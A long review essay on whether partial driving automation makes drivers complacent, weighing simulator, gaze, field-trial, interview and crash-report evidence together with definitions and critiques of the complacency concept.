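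P3 also shrank from the first drive to the sixth, and participants reported feeling sleepier. The researchers had shuffled the order of the drives, so this decline was not due to automated drives clustering at the end. But because each person switched between the modes, the experiment can't show whether attention declines faster in one than in the other. Reaction times got faster until the fourth drive, presumably through practice, even while the brain response that supposedly measures attention to the task was weakening.

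The difference between the modes has also appeared on real roads. Vasta and Biondi list a study by Figalová and colleagues in which 30 drivers showed smaller brain responses to sounds under Level 2 automation than in manual driving.

### Looking at billboards

Gaze is more closely related to hazard detection, since a driver who never looks towards a hazard will probably miss it. Jalal Eddine and colleagues studied what drivers look at instead of the road. Twenty-seven students and research staff at the University of Windsor in Canada drove a simulator along a straight two-lane highway, once manually and once with partial automation. There was no car ahead of them and nothing went wrong. In each drive they passed ten billboards with well-known logos. Afterwards, the researchers gave them a surprise test, showing them 35 logos and asking which ones they had passed.

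| Measure | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Separate looks at billboards | 12 | 23 |
| Total time looking at billboards | 3.2 s | 6.3 s |
| Billboards looked at, out of ten | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Billboards recognised, out of ten | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Recognised, of those looked at | 51% | 70% |
| Time looking at the road and mirrors | 65% | 42% |

Drivers using automation looked at more billboards and remembered more of the ones they looked at. Jalal Eddine and colleagues conclude that these drivers were taking in things unrelated to driving, not just staring into space. That could make them slower to return their attention to the road. The participants also rated the automated drive about half as mentally demanding as the manual one.

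The billboards account for very little of the time spent looking away from the road. The analysis covered gaze over the last half-kilometre before each billboard, about three minutes per drive at 100 km/h. The time spent looking at the road fell from 65% to 42% of that period, or by about 40 seconds. Drivers spent only three of those seconds looking at the billboards and the rest looking elsewhere, perhaps at the scenery or the dashboard.

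Gaze is also an imperfect measure of what people notice. The averages imply that participants recognised roughly 40% of the billboards they had no recorded look at, but wrongly claimed to have seen only 9% of the logos that never appeared. Either they saw some billboards in their peripheral vision or the eye tracker missed some brief looks.

The changes during the drive fit less easily with the simple idea that automation makes attention fade. Between the first three billboards and the last three, the number that participants looked at under automation fell from 2.7 to 2.1, but they remained just as likely to recognise the ones they had looked at. In manual driving, they looked at as many billboards as before, but their chance of recognising those fell by about 34 percentage points. Jalal Eddine and colleagues say that this might be a vigilance decrement due to monotonous driving. If so,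 manual drivers kept moving their eyes as usual but took in less of what they saw.

A less worrying possibility is that manual drivers may have learned that the billboards didn't matter and sensibly ignored them, which wouldn't show whether they would notice a stopped car. The evidence is also thin. Each comparison rests on at most three billboards per person, and the plausible range for the 34-point fall runs from 10 to 58. A significant fall in one mode but not in the other is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference. The length of the drives is uncertain too. The paper gives it as ten minutes, but passing ten billboards about 3 km apart would take about 16 minutes at that speed.

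### Where else drivers look

In most other studies, drivers also looked at the road less under automation. Morando and colleagues, cited by Jalal Eddine and colleagues, found that Tesla drivers looked at the road 76% of the time in manual driving and 64% with the automation on. But Vasta and Biondi also list studies without a clear difference. Dunn and colleagues followed two groups of drivers for about a year, and found that drivers looked away more under automation in the group of 30 but not in the group of 120.

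In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 34 drivers in a simulator. The drivers kept their eyes mainly on the road in manual driving but looked for long periods at a tablet beside them under automation. The tablet displayed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, so a driver who looked at it instead of the road may have been supervising the car conscientiously. The car had a Level 3 system, which asks the driver to take over when it needs help, so the results may not apply to Level 2.

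Drivers who look away more on average don't necessarily see hazards later. In Lee and colleagues' nine-minute town drives, drivers using automation looked at the real hazards about as soon as manual drivers did. A moving pedestrian may draw the eye when a stationary car on a motorway would not. Or drivers may look away mostly when the road seems empty, though a hazard could still appear while they do.

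Testing whether complacency grows requires following gaze over the course of a drive, and few studies have done this. Vasta and Biondi found only one, and they could not include its results in their pooled estimate. Miller and Boyle had 48 people drive a simulator for 40 minutes on each of three days. Glances away from the road were longer in the last part of the drive than in the first under automation, but not in manual driving. Vasta and Biondi decline to conclude anything from a single study. In *Supervisory Gaze Behaviour Under Different Automation Durations in Level 2 Driving*, Chouchane, Lee and colleagues (2026) study the same problem with a finer measure, the probability that a driver looking at one area will look at another one next. They relate these probabilities to how ready the driver is to take over. This measure could reveal a change in the pattern of checking even if the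 total time spent looking at the road stayed the same.

### Commuters with and without automation

The strongest evidence that automation makes little difference to alertness comes from ordinary commuting. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) lent Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks to 30 people in Utah who had never used such a system. Cameras filmed them on the interstate part of their commute. They could use the automation whenever they liked, except on one randomly chosen day each week, when the researchers told them to leave it off.

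Cooper and colleagues analysed video from that day and from one other day each week with similar weather, 297 hours in total. Coders recorded signs of fatigue, such as yawning, heavy eyelids and nodding heads, as well as fidgeting, texting, phone calls and other side tasks. Tape over part of the monitor kept the coders from seeing whether the automation was on.

This gave the researchers two kinds of manual driving to compare with automated driving, and the results differed. Drivers showed more fatigue, fidgeting and side tasks under automation than when they chose to drive manually. None of the three differed significantly between automated driving and the days when drivers had to drive manually, though if anything they fidgeted more on those manual days.

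The likely reason is that drivers chose when to use the automation. They used it less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, so the manual driving they chose included more difficult stretches, where people rarely yawn or text. Anyone who compared automated driving only with this manual driving would mistake the effects of easier roads for effects of the automation. The days without automation largely avoid this problem. Some bias remains because those days covered the whole commute, including stretches where drivers would have switched the system off anyway. This should have made automated driving look worse, but it did not look significantly worse.

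The drivers could also do things that are usually forbidden in simulator experiments, such as shifting in their seats or turning on the radio. They turned on the radio more often under automation than in either kind of manual driving. Such habits may keep people awake on a dull road. If so, laboratory studies exaggerate how sleepy automation makes drivers.

Yawning and heavy eyelids are late and obvious signs of drowsiness, and a driver can miss a hazard while looking wide awake. The researchers did not measure hazard detection or compare the beginning of each commute with the end. Participants could qualify with a commute of only 20 minutes each way. The study is good evidence against a large increase in visible drowsiness on ordinary commutes, but it provides little evidence about a steeper decline over a long drive.

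### Pooled results on workload and gaze

Individual studies disagree, which is one reason to pool them. Vasta and Biondi expressed each study's result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between manual and automated driving divided by the spread of the measurements. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a positive number means the measure was higher under automation, and the range is the 95% confidence interval.

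| Measure | Pooled difference | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload from behaviour, mostly detection response tasks | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Workload from brain and body signals | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Workload as drivers rated it | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Looking away from driving | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
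| Side tasks, simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side tasks, real roads | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The overall figure for workload is close to zero, but it averages measures with opposing results. Drivers tended to rate automated driving as less demanding than manual driving, while their slower button presses, as usually interpreted, suggest it was slightly more demanding. If having too little to do can also slow the presses, the two results need not conflict, but then they measure different things and it makes no sense to average them. Drivers rated manual driving as clearly more demanding than automated driving when they had a side task in both modes (a difference of 0.58), and about equally demanding when they had none.

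The effect on gaze is the best supported. It is medium-sized and holds for looks at the instrument panel and out of the window, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that unpublished null results had inflated it. They did find signs of this inflation for workload and side tasks. The effect on side tasks also comes mainly from three groups of simulator drivers and was not significant on real roads, which fits what Cooper and colleagues saw among commuters.

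Almost all of these figures compare averages over whole drives, so they cannot show whether drivers look away more as the drive goes on. Vasta and Biondi reviewed the few studies that tracked workload over time and found them too contradictory to support a conclusion.

### Whether any of these measures can identify a cause

The most consistent findings across measures are that drivers look at the road less under automation and that they tire in both modes. Results are much less consistent on whether automation makes attention decline faster. Response times in Biondi's study and glances in Miller and Boyle's suggest that it does, but alpha and beta rhythms in Scanlon's study rose at about the same rate in both modes.

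Gaze is a natural measure of complacency because drivers check the road mostly by looking at it, but they also look away for other reasons. A sleepy driver's eyes may close, and a bored driver may read billboards to stay awake, even if neither has decided that the car can be trusted. Vasta and Biondi favour boredom as the reason drivers look away. Brain activity and response times are better than gaze for detecting a loss of alertness, but they don't measure what the driver believes about the car.

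Recording gaze and hazard detection together over a long drive with hard-to-spot hazards would help show why drivers miss them. If drivers using automation increasingly missed hazards they had never looked at, reduced checking would be a plausible cause, though sleepiness could produce the same result. If they looked straight at the hazards and still failed to report them, reduced checking could not explain the misses. Existing experiments have only part of this design. Lee and colleagues tracked gaze towards real hazards, but for only nine minutes at a time. Scanlon and colleagues used hour-long drives, but almost nobody missed the hazards.

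## What complacency means and what would show it

Drivers look at the road less under partial automation, but this is complacency only if they look less than they should and do so because a machine is doing the work. Both conditions are hard to establish, and researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether complacency explains missed failures or is only a name for them.

### A definition in three parts

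*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) finds that most definitions of complacency have three parts. A person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. The person may miss a failure, respond to it too late, or act on wrong information from the machine. In a Level 2 car, checking mostly means looking at the road, because that is where the driver can see what the car has failed to handle.

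On this definition, complacency is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, so a person can have one without the other. A pilot who trusts the autopilot completely may still scan the instruments on schedule because the procedure requires it. An operator with more pressing work may neglect a machine they distrust. Merritt and colleagues still expect trust to make complacency more likely, other things being equal, and they cite an earlier study in which people with more trust in the automation monitored it less effectively.

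Distraction means that attention has gone to something else, for whatever reason. A driver texting in a car with no automation is distracted, but has no automated system to neglect. Fatigue is also different, since tired drivers may check rarely even though they are trying to check often. The vigilance decrement is a measured fall in detection, and complacency is one of its possible causes. Several of these can occur together. For example, a driver who trusts the car may pick up a phone they would otherwise have left alone, and then miss a hazard because they are reading a message.

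### Constant and varying reliability

The idea of complacency comes from aviation, where investigators had listed poor monitoring of automated systems among the causes of several major accidents. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people worked on a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel, and monitored an automated routine that detected system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

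The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

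This design helps rule out tiredness as an explanation, which most driving experiments don't do. Both groups had been watching for the same length of time, so tiredness from watching should have affected them about equally, and the difference between them must come from how the automation behaved. But this doesn't quite show that they trusted the automation too much, because automation that gets noticeably better or worse every ten minutes may also be more interesting to watch, and so keep people more alert.

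The automation didn't have to be very reliable, either. The group with constant reliability included people whose automation stayed at the low level throughout, and it is hard to see why they would have trusted it. Perhaps they had learned what to expect. The level of reliability probably matters too. Merritt and colleagues describe complacency in this experiment as greatest when reliability was both constant and high. In another experiment they cite, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the job without automation.

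Molloy and Parasuraman studied a harder case in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), in which the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. Many people who had other tasks to do missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. A single failure is much closer to what happens on a motorway than repeated failures are. But comparing early failures with late ones can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of time spent watching, a problem the 1993 design had avoided. By the last ten minutes, participants had seen more faultless performance, which might have increased their trust, and had also been watching for longer, which might have worn down their attention.

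### Attention shared between tasks

The most influential account of complacency centres on the contrast between one task and several. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. People favour the manual tasks because those get done only if they do them, while the automated one usually gets done anyway. According to Merritt and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey accept that this may be a rational way to divide attention when the machine is very reliable. However, the person may then notice a failure late or not at all.

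Eye-tracking studies partly support this account. Merritt and colleagues describe several in which people who missed the automation's failures had looked less at the part of the screen where the failures appeared. But in two other experiments, researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen to make it easier to watch, and complacency persisted. Merritt and colleagues conclude that complacency depends on where people direct their attention, which is not always where they are looking.

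A Level 2 system takes over the manual tasks of steering and speed control and leaves the driver only the monitoring. Someone in a simulator who only has to watch for hazards and press a button therefore resembles the 1993 participants who had a single task and did very well at it. So if hazard detection falls during such a drive, Parasuraman and Manzey's account gives no particular reason to blame complacency.

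The people with a single task in 1993 were as free to daydream as any driver, yet their detection did not depend on how reliable the automation was. This suggests that a driver's own thoughts do not compete with the road in the way a second task does. But the participants worked in half-hour sessions with repeated malfunctions, so they may not be a good guide to a long and uneventful drive. The account still fits real cars better than it fits most simulators, because real drivers have phones, passengers and navigation screens. The driver in the San Antonio crash, for example, was looking for a charging station.

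### How often to check a reliable machine

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that researchers were inferring complacency from missed failures without first working out how often people ought to have checked. Someone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, even if they divide their attention in the best possible way. A missed failure is therefore evidence of complacency only if the person checked less often than the optimal rate.

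An invented example shows how such a rate might be worked out. Suppose a driver has another task and looks up at regular intervals. A stopped car comes into view twelve seconds ahead, and the driver needs the last four seconds to react and brake, so they have to look up during the first eight. If they look up at least every eight seconds, they always see the car in time. If they look up every T seconds, with T above eight, they miss it with probability 1 − 8/T.

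To find the best interval, suppose that each look carries a penalty of one unit, for interrupting whatever else the driver is doing, and that hitting a stopped car carries a penalty of a million units. The last two columns of the table give the average penalty per hour, first for a car that fails to deal with a stopped vehicle once in 100 hours, then for one that fails once in 5,000 hours.

| Driver looks up | Looks per hour | Stopped cars missed | Cost per hour, one failure in 100 hours | Cost per hour, one failure in 5,000 hours |
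|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4 seconds | 900 | 0% | 900 | 900 |
| Every 8 seconds | 450 | 0% | 450 | 450 |
| Every 16 seconds | 225 | 50% | 5,225 | 325 |
| Every 32 seconds | 113 | 75% | 7,613 | 263 |
| Never | 0 | 100% | 10,000 | 200 |

With the less reliable car, the driver should look up every eight seconds. Looking more often gains nothing, while looking less often soon greatly increases the expected harm from crashes. With the more reliable car, the best policy is never to look. The switch comes at about one failure in 2,200 hours, where the expected harm from crashes equals the effort of looking 450 times an hour. Below that level of reliability, the best interval is the same whether the car fails once in 100 hours or once in 1,000, because a stopped vehicle stays in view for the same length of time.

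A driver who relaxes as the car continues to perform reliably may be making a mistake, even if they are right that failures are rare. If they look up every 16 seconds, they will miss half of the failures that do occur.

The example also supports Moray and Inagaki's objection. Suppose that once in 5,000 hours another vehicle pulls out and leaves the driver only two seconds to look up. Someone who looks up every eight seconds will miss three out of four of these vehicles. To catch them all, the driver would have to look up every two seconds, and would lose an extra 1,350 units an hour to prevent an average loss of 150. This driver misses hazards but is already checking at the best rate, so calling them complacent would be wrong.

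*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to the way people divide their attention. Here too, the best checking strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. The researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. The researchers consider this improvement inconsistent with complacency, since people who are growing complacent should become less efficient.

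The finding also helps interpret the 1993 experiment. If the best checking rate doesn't depend on reliability, the groups with constant and varying reliability should have checked equally often, and they can't both have checked at the best rate if one missed far more failures. This partly answers Moray and Inagaki, because it shows that at least one group checked badly without calculating the ideal rate, although it doesn't show why that group did so.

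### Which norm applies to a driver

In the table, each look at the road carries a penalty because the driver has something else worth doing. Under the SAE standard, the driver is not supposed to have anything else to do, so looking carries no penalty and the best policy is never to look away. If falling short of that policy is complacency, nearly everyone who uses a Level 2 system is complacent, including a driver who reads one billboard, and the word no longer separates dangerous drivers from ordinary ones.

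Another possible norm is how often the same person looks at the road when driving manually. It is easy to measure, and by this norm drivers in most of the gaze studies check too little under automation. But manual drivers look at the road partly to steer. A driver whose car steers itself could skip those looks and still see every hazard. That may be why drivers in the Leeds simulator looked at real hazards about equally soon in both modes.

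The most defensible norm for driving is probably the one in the example, which is based on how long hazards stay visible and how long drivers need to respond. The norm would differ between an empty motorway and a street with pedestrians, so no single figure, such as looking at the road 70% of the time, would work for both. An experimenter would also have to set the norm before seeing which drivers missed hazards.

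### Whether complacency is only a label

Dekker and Hollnagel made a more sweeping criticism in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), where complacency is their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argue that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also argue that no result can refute these models, and that people stretch them to cover situations they were never meant for.

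If an accident investigator explains a missed hazard by saying the driver was complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed hazard, the explanation adds nothing. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge the same circularity in definitions that allow researchers to infer complacency only after an error. Calling a driver complacent may also be unfair. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault may lie in the design of the system.

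Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this criticism in 2008. They argued that situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust are falsifiable ideas that help predict how people perform with complex systems. This supports the idea of complacency only indirectly, since it isn't one of the three they defended. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) list complacency, trust, vigilance and boredom as separate hidden states of a human operator. They grant that such states are controversial and hard to define or measure, but consider them useful to engineers who must predict how a person and a machine will behave together.

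*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* offers a better answer to the charge of relabelling, because it proposes a mechanism. Connectionist models are computer simulations in which a network of simple units learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. Unlike a mere label, this model could reproduce the basic complacency effect and the effects of varying the automation's reliability, of task complexity, and of handing control back to the person from time to time. But researchers already knew all four results when the model was built, so reproducing them is less impressive than predicting new ones would have been.

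The 1993 experiment is perhaps the best reply to the criticism, though it came first. If Parasuraman and colleagues had found that people detected failures equally well whether reliability was constant or varied, that would have counted against complacency. The idea was therefore open to refutation, at least in that experiment.

Dekker and Hollnagel recommend that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. Defining complacency by how often somebody checks a machine largely follows their recommendation, but it also limits what complacency can explain. If complacency just means checking too seldom, it can explain why a driver missed a stopped car but not why the driver checked so seldom. The reason might be trust, boredom or sleepiness. The usual explanation of missed hazards is that trust in the car reduces checking, so it needs evidence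 about trust as well as about checking.

### Asking people how complacent they are

Some researchers have tried to measure complacency with questionnaires. In the early 1990s, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, meant to measure a person's general tendency to become complacent. Four readers who knew the subject cut 100 candidate items to 16. One of the published items is about whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

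Merritt and colleagues point out that most of this scale concerns trust in technology, not monitoring. They wrote ten new items about using and monitoring automation when one is busy, and gave them to 475 people online along with the old scale. The new items fell into two groups. Those about using automation to ease one's workload correlated moderately with the old scale, but those about monitoring did not correlate with it. Researchers had therefore relied for 25 years on a questionnaire that seems to measure little of people's attitudes to checking.

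Merritt and colleagues also described imaginary situations to the same people and asked how often they would check the automation in each. Of the participants' other answers, only those about monitoring predicted how often they said they would check. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.42, so those answers accounted for about 18% of the variation. The study did not observe anyone monitoring automation, and drivers who say that people should always check it may still look away from the road. Merritt and colleagues suggest eye tracking as the next step.

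### Three hard cases

The definition can be hard to apply to drivers. Suppose a driver is looking at the road but fails to notice a pedestrian stepping out. The driver was not complacent if checking means looking, but may have been if it means paying attention, as Merritt and colleagues' conclusion suggests, since people can stare ahead while thinking about something else. The second reading is more realistic, but researchers can only record where someone looks and have to infer attention from other evidence. If that evidence is just the missed pedestrian, the argument is circular again. To call this driver complacent, researchers would need independent evidence of inattention, such as a weaker brain response to the road scene, and a reason to think that the car's reliability had caused it.

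The experimenter has told a second driver that the car cannot detect hazards, as all the drivers in the Leeds simulator were told. If the driver believes this, they have no reason to leave hazards to the car, but they could still check too rarely. They might trust the car to stay in its lane and look away for that reason, forgetting that it cannot detect pedestrians. Or they might be bored. The three-part definition would call the driver complacent in both cases, because it does not require trust in the machine. The usual explanation relies on trust, so it fits only the first case.

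Such warnings are also common outside the laboratory. When Tesla gave selected owners early access to its Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system for city streets as well as highways, it told them by email that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and, in the next sentence, "Do not become complacent."

The third driver steers and controls the speed manually, but watches the road less carefully because the car has automatic emergency braking. This driver relies on the braking system as a backup and may crash if it fails, but doesn't have to monitor it and take over when it fails, as a driver must with a Level 2 system. Strictly, then, the case falls outside the definition, which begins with a person monitoring automation, but it is similar enough to complacency that one could reasonably widen the definition to include it. The case also matters for any argument that starts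 from a decline during manual driving. Such an argument can assume that a manual driver has no machine to trust only if the car has no such backup or the driver doesn't count on it.

### Drivers over four weeks

Laboratory participants rarely spend more than a few hours with an automated system, whereas owners use theirs for years. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 and recorded all their trips. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the car in front, and Pilot Assist, which adds continuous steering and makes it Level 2. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they took both hands off the wheel or handled a phone or other electronic device.

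The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to disengage from driving. Their odds of taking both hands off the wheel or handling a phone rose significantly compared with manual driving. As the study went on, drivers using adaptive cruise control were disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less.

The increase in disengagement seems to depend on the automated steering, because drivers who had simply grown careless from being used to the car, or to being recorded, should have disengaged more with cruise control too. That fits complacency, since a car that steers itself gives the driver more to rely on. But the explanation could also be more mechanical, since a driver who has to steer needs at least one hand on the wheel and regular looks at the road, which makes texting harder regardless of what they think of the car.

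Ten drivers is a small sample, and hand position and phone use measure checking only indirectly. A driver with both hands in their lap may be watching the road closely. The drivers may also have been learning how long Pilot Assist would let them keep their hands off the wheel, without coming to believe that it would handle every hazard. Reagan and colleagues call for systems that monitor the driver's head or eyes, which would measure checking more directly.

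The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, published a study by Dunn and colleagues that compared drivers with different amounts of practice using partial automation. Drivers who owned cars with these systems were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with the systems on as with them off. Drivers who had borrowed their cars and were less familiar with the systems were, if anything, more distracted with them off. This suggests that people grow more relaxed with experience. But the owners, unlike the borrowers, had chosen to buy the technology, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Cooper and colleagues filmed Utah commuters for six to eight weeks and found that side tasks were no more common under automation than on days when the researchers had told the commuters to drive manually.

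### What Tesla drivers report

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. The interviews averaged well over an hour. All the drivers had Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system for highways, and 82% also had Full Self-Driving Beta. On average, they had used Autopilot for more than two years and the Beta for about eight months.

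Many of these drivers described becoming complacent with Autopilot as they gained experience. Their hands, feet and eyes relaxed, and some reported letting their minds wander or even falling asleep. Twenty-two described relying on Autopilot too much, either because it had proved reliable over time or because they expected it to keep them safe when they were distracted, impaired or driving in bad weather. But 47 said Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings, and 73 said it reduced their workload.

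With Full Self-Driving Beta, by contrast, 25 drivers reported more workload and 19 reported more stress, because they had to be ready for the car to do something dangerous at any moment. Most of the drivers had used both systems, so the contrast is unlikely to come from some drivers being more careful than others. It resembles the 1993 result, in which people monitored automation more closely when its performance varied. However, people also use the two systems in different places, and city streets demand more attention than highways whether or not the driver trusts the car.

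The interviews are better evidence that complacency occurs than of how common it is. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited participants through Tesla forums and social media. Of the participants, 91% were men, and Tesla had chosen many of them for the Beta because of their high safety scores. The counts include only people who mentioned a behavior, and others may have done the same without mentioning it. Drivers who say Autopilot has made them more aware may also be wrong. The Macquarie University participants seem to have misjudged their awareness, since they rated it higher under automation but reacted later.

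Some of the behaviour is also hard to describe as complacency. For example, some drivers hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car would register a hand. Nordhoff and colleagues treat this as a knowing violation of how Tesla intends people to use the system. These drivers decided to drive hands-free rather than slipping into checking too little, perhaps because they trusted the car or found the reminders annoying.

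### Complacency in crash reports

The NTSB's 2026 report on Ford's BlueCruise covers a second fatal crash as well as the one in San Antonio. On 3 March 2024, another Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise engaged hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. The NTSB found that moments earlier, a driver ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars, but had then lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

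In both cases the NTSB attributed the driver's failure to respond to overreliance on the automation. In the Philadelphia case it also listed alcohol impairment, distraction (probably by a phone) and speeding. It recommended that the US road-safety regulator require Level 2 cars to have driver monitoring that can minimise disengagement, "automation complacency" and misuse.

The Philadelphia crash is weak evidence for complacency, because people who are drunk, speeding and using a phone also crash cars that have no automation. To show that overreliance mattered, one would need reason to think that this driver would have behaved differently in manual driving, for example by leaving the phone alone. The San Antonio crash is stronger evidence, because the driver looked away from the road for most of the last five seconds, which few people would do while steering at 75 mph. But the NTSB still had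 to infer what the driver believed about the car from what he did, and Dekker and Hollnagel object to that kind of inference.

The NTSB faulted Ford's monitoring system as well as the drivers. It found that the system did not effectively reduce visual distraction and disengagement. It also wants Level 2 systems to warn drivers about short glances away from the road that add up over a long period, as well as single long ones. Such a system would apply a norm for checking the road during the drive, before anyone knew whether the driver would miss something. Investigators could also use its records to see whether a driver who crashed had been checking less than usual, or less than other drivers on the same road.

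### Weeks of use and minutes of driving

The field trial, the interviews and the comparison of owners with borrowers all concern changes over weeks, months or years, while the hazard experiments concern changes over about 40 minutes. Evidence for the slower change doesn't establish the faster one, because a driver could look at the road less from week to week and still check it as often at the end of each drive as at the start.

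The 1993 experiment suggests that complacency can develop within a session, since the difference between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes. But its participants were new to the automation and still learning what it could do, whereas an owner who has used Autopilot for two years has little left to learn in the next half-hour. If growing trust causes the decline within a drive, the decline should be steepest in new users and shallow in people who have used the system for years. Experience should make much less difference if the cause is tiredness or boredom.

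Drivers' behavior at the start of the next drive could also help to separate trust from tiredness. Suppose a new user looks at the road 80% of the time at the beginning of a drive and 65% at the end. Tiredness would mostly wear off overnight, so the driver should start the next day at about 80% again. Trust that came from seeing the car perform well should last longer, so the driver should start closer to 65%. The test isn't perfect, because some people may become cautious again each time they switch the system on. Miller and Boyle's three-day simulator study came close to this test. Glances away from the road grew longer within the automated drives, but to apply the test we would also need to know whether those glances were short again at the start of the second and third days.

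## The argument from the decline in manual driving

The definition of complacency, together with the decline in manual driving, yields an argument against the complacency explanation:

1. Complacency requires an automated system that the person monitors.
2. Manual driving has no such system.
3. Hazard detection still declines during manual driving.
4. So something other than complacency causes the decline in manual driving.

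The conclusion follows from the three premises. But it is about manual driving, and people who blame complacency are usually talking about automated cars.

In a 2019 Rice University news release about the group's follow-up experiment, Pat DeLucia, who ran the Texas Tech experiments with Greenlee and Newton, suggested as one possibility that people get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. DeLucia also mentioned earlier research in which people watching for rare events got worse at it over time. The four-step argument counts against the view that complacency explains every decline in drivers' vigilance, but not against DeLucia's view, because DeLucia never said that complacency was the only cause.

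### Complacency about a quiet road

In everyday speech, people can be complacent about a road as well as a machine. Someone who has driven the same empty stretch for years may expect nothing to happen and stop looking far ahead. If this counts as complacency, manual drivers can be complacent too, so the argument fails at its first step.

There is some evidence that drivers on monotonous roads think they are more alert than they are. In *Assessing Drivers' Vigilance State During Monotonous Driving*, Schmidt, Kincses and colleagues had people drive for about three hours on a quiet German motorway. Towards the end, the drivers reported feeling better, but their responses to test tones did not improve. In *Drivers' inability to assess their level of alertness on monotonous highways*, Larue, Michael and Rakotonirainy (2011) compared 25 people's ratings of their own alertness with their brain activity,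 before and after 40-minute simulator drives. When the roadside had been monotonous and the brain recordings indicated low alertness, drivers rated themselves far too high about 80% of the time. They rarely did so on roads with varied scenery.

The second result is less reliable than it sounds. In nearly all the large errors after the drives, people rated themselves less alert than the recordings suggested, so the overestimates must come from a handful of drives. Both experiments also examined how drivers judged themselves rather than the road. Still, a driver who feels alert has little reason to take a break or look around more carefully.

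Widening "complacency" to cover overconfidence about quiet roads would answer the argument, but the complacency explanation would then explain much less. Drivers can be overconfident about a road in either mode, so this alone can't explain why detection would fall further under automation. The broader explanation would also be harder to test. Parasuraman and colleagues tested complacency in 1993 by varying the automation's reliability. An experimenter can't vary the reliability of a quiet road, only the number of hazards on it, which also changes the driver's task.

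The remedies are different too. Ford could have told owners in the manual that the cruise control ignores stopped vehicles at high speed. That warning might help a driver who trusts the car too much, but not one who thinks the motorway is clear. It seems better to keep the narrow meaning of complacency and call the second driver's mistake overconfidence about the road.

### Driver aids in manual cars

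Most new cars have some automatic systems. McWilliams and Ward note that manual driving, which is Level 0 on the SAE scale, can include automatic transmission and anti-lock brakes. SAE's definition of Level 0 also allows active safety systems such as automatic emergency braking, because they act only briefly and don't take over part of the driving. So a manual driver may have warnings and automatic braking to rely on.

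Relying on emergency brakes falls outside the strict definition of complacency. If we count it anyway, it could explain why some manual drivers look at the road too little throughout a drive, but it is a poor explanation of a decline within one drive. On most drives the brakes never come on, so forty uneventful minutes give the driver no new evidence that they work. The driver of a Level 2 car, by contrast, sees at every bend that the car can steer.

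The objection hardly applies in a simulator, where the manual car has only the aids that the experimenters program into it, but it is harder to rule out in a real car. Schmidt's drivers used a Mercedes S-Class with a speed limit of 130 km/h for the experiment, and the paper doesn't mention whether they could use cruise control. If they used it, they steered for three hours but controlled their speed only some of the time.

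### What gets worse on a long manual drive

The premise that hazard detection declines in manual driving needs the most checking. Later papers disagree about whether manual drivers got worse in the comparison by Greenlee and colleagues, so evidence from other studies would help. Mishler and Chen cite two works for this decline, but that research is mostly about steering and alertness.

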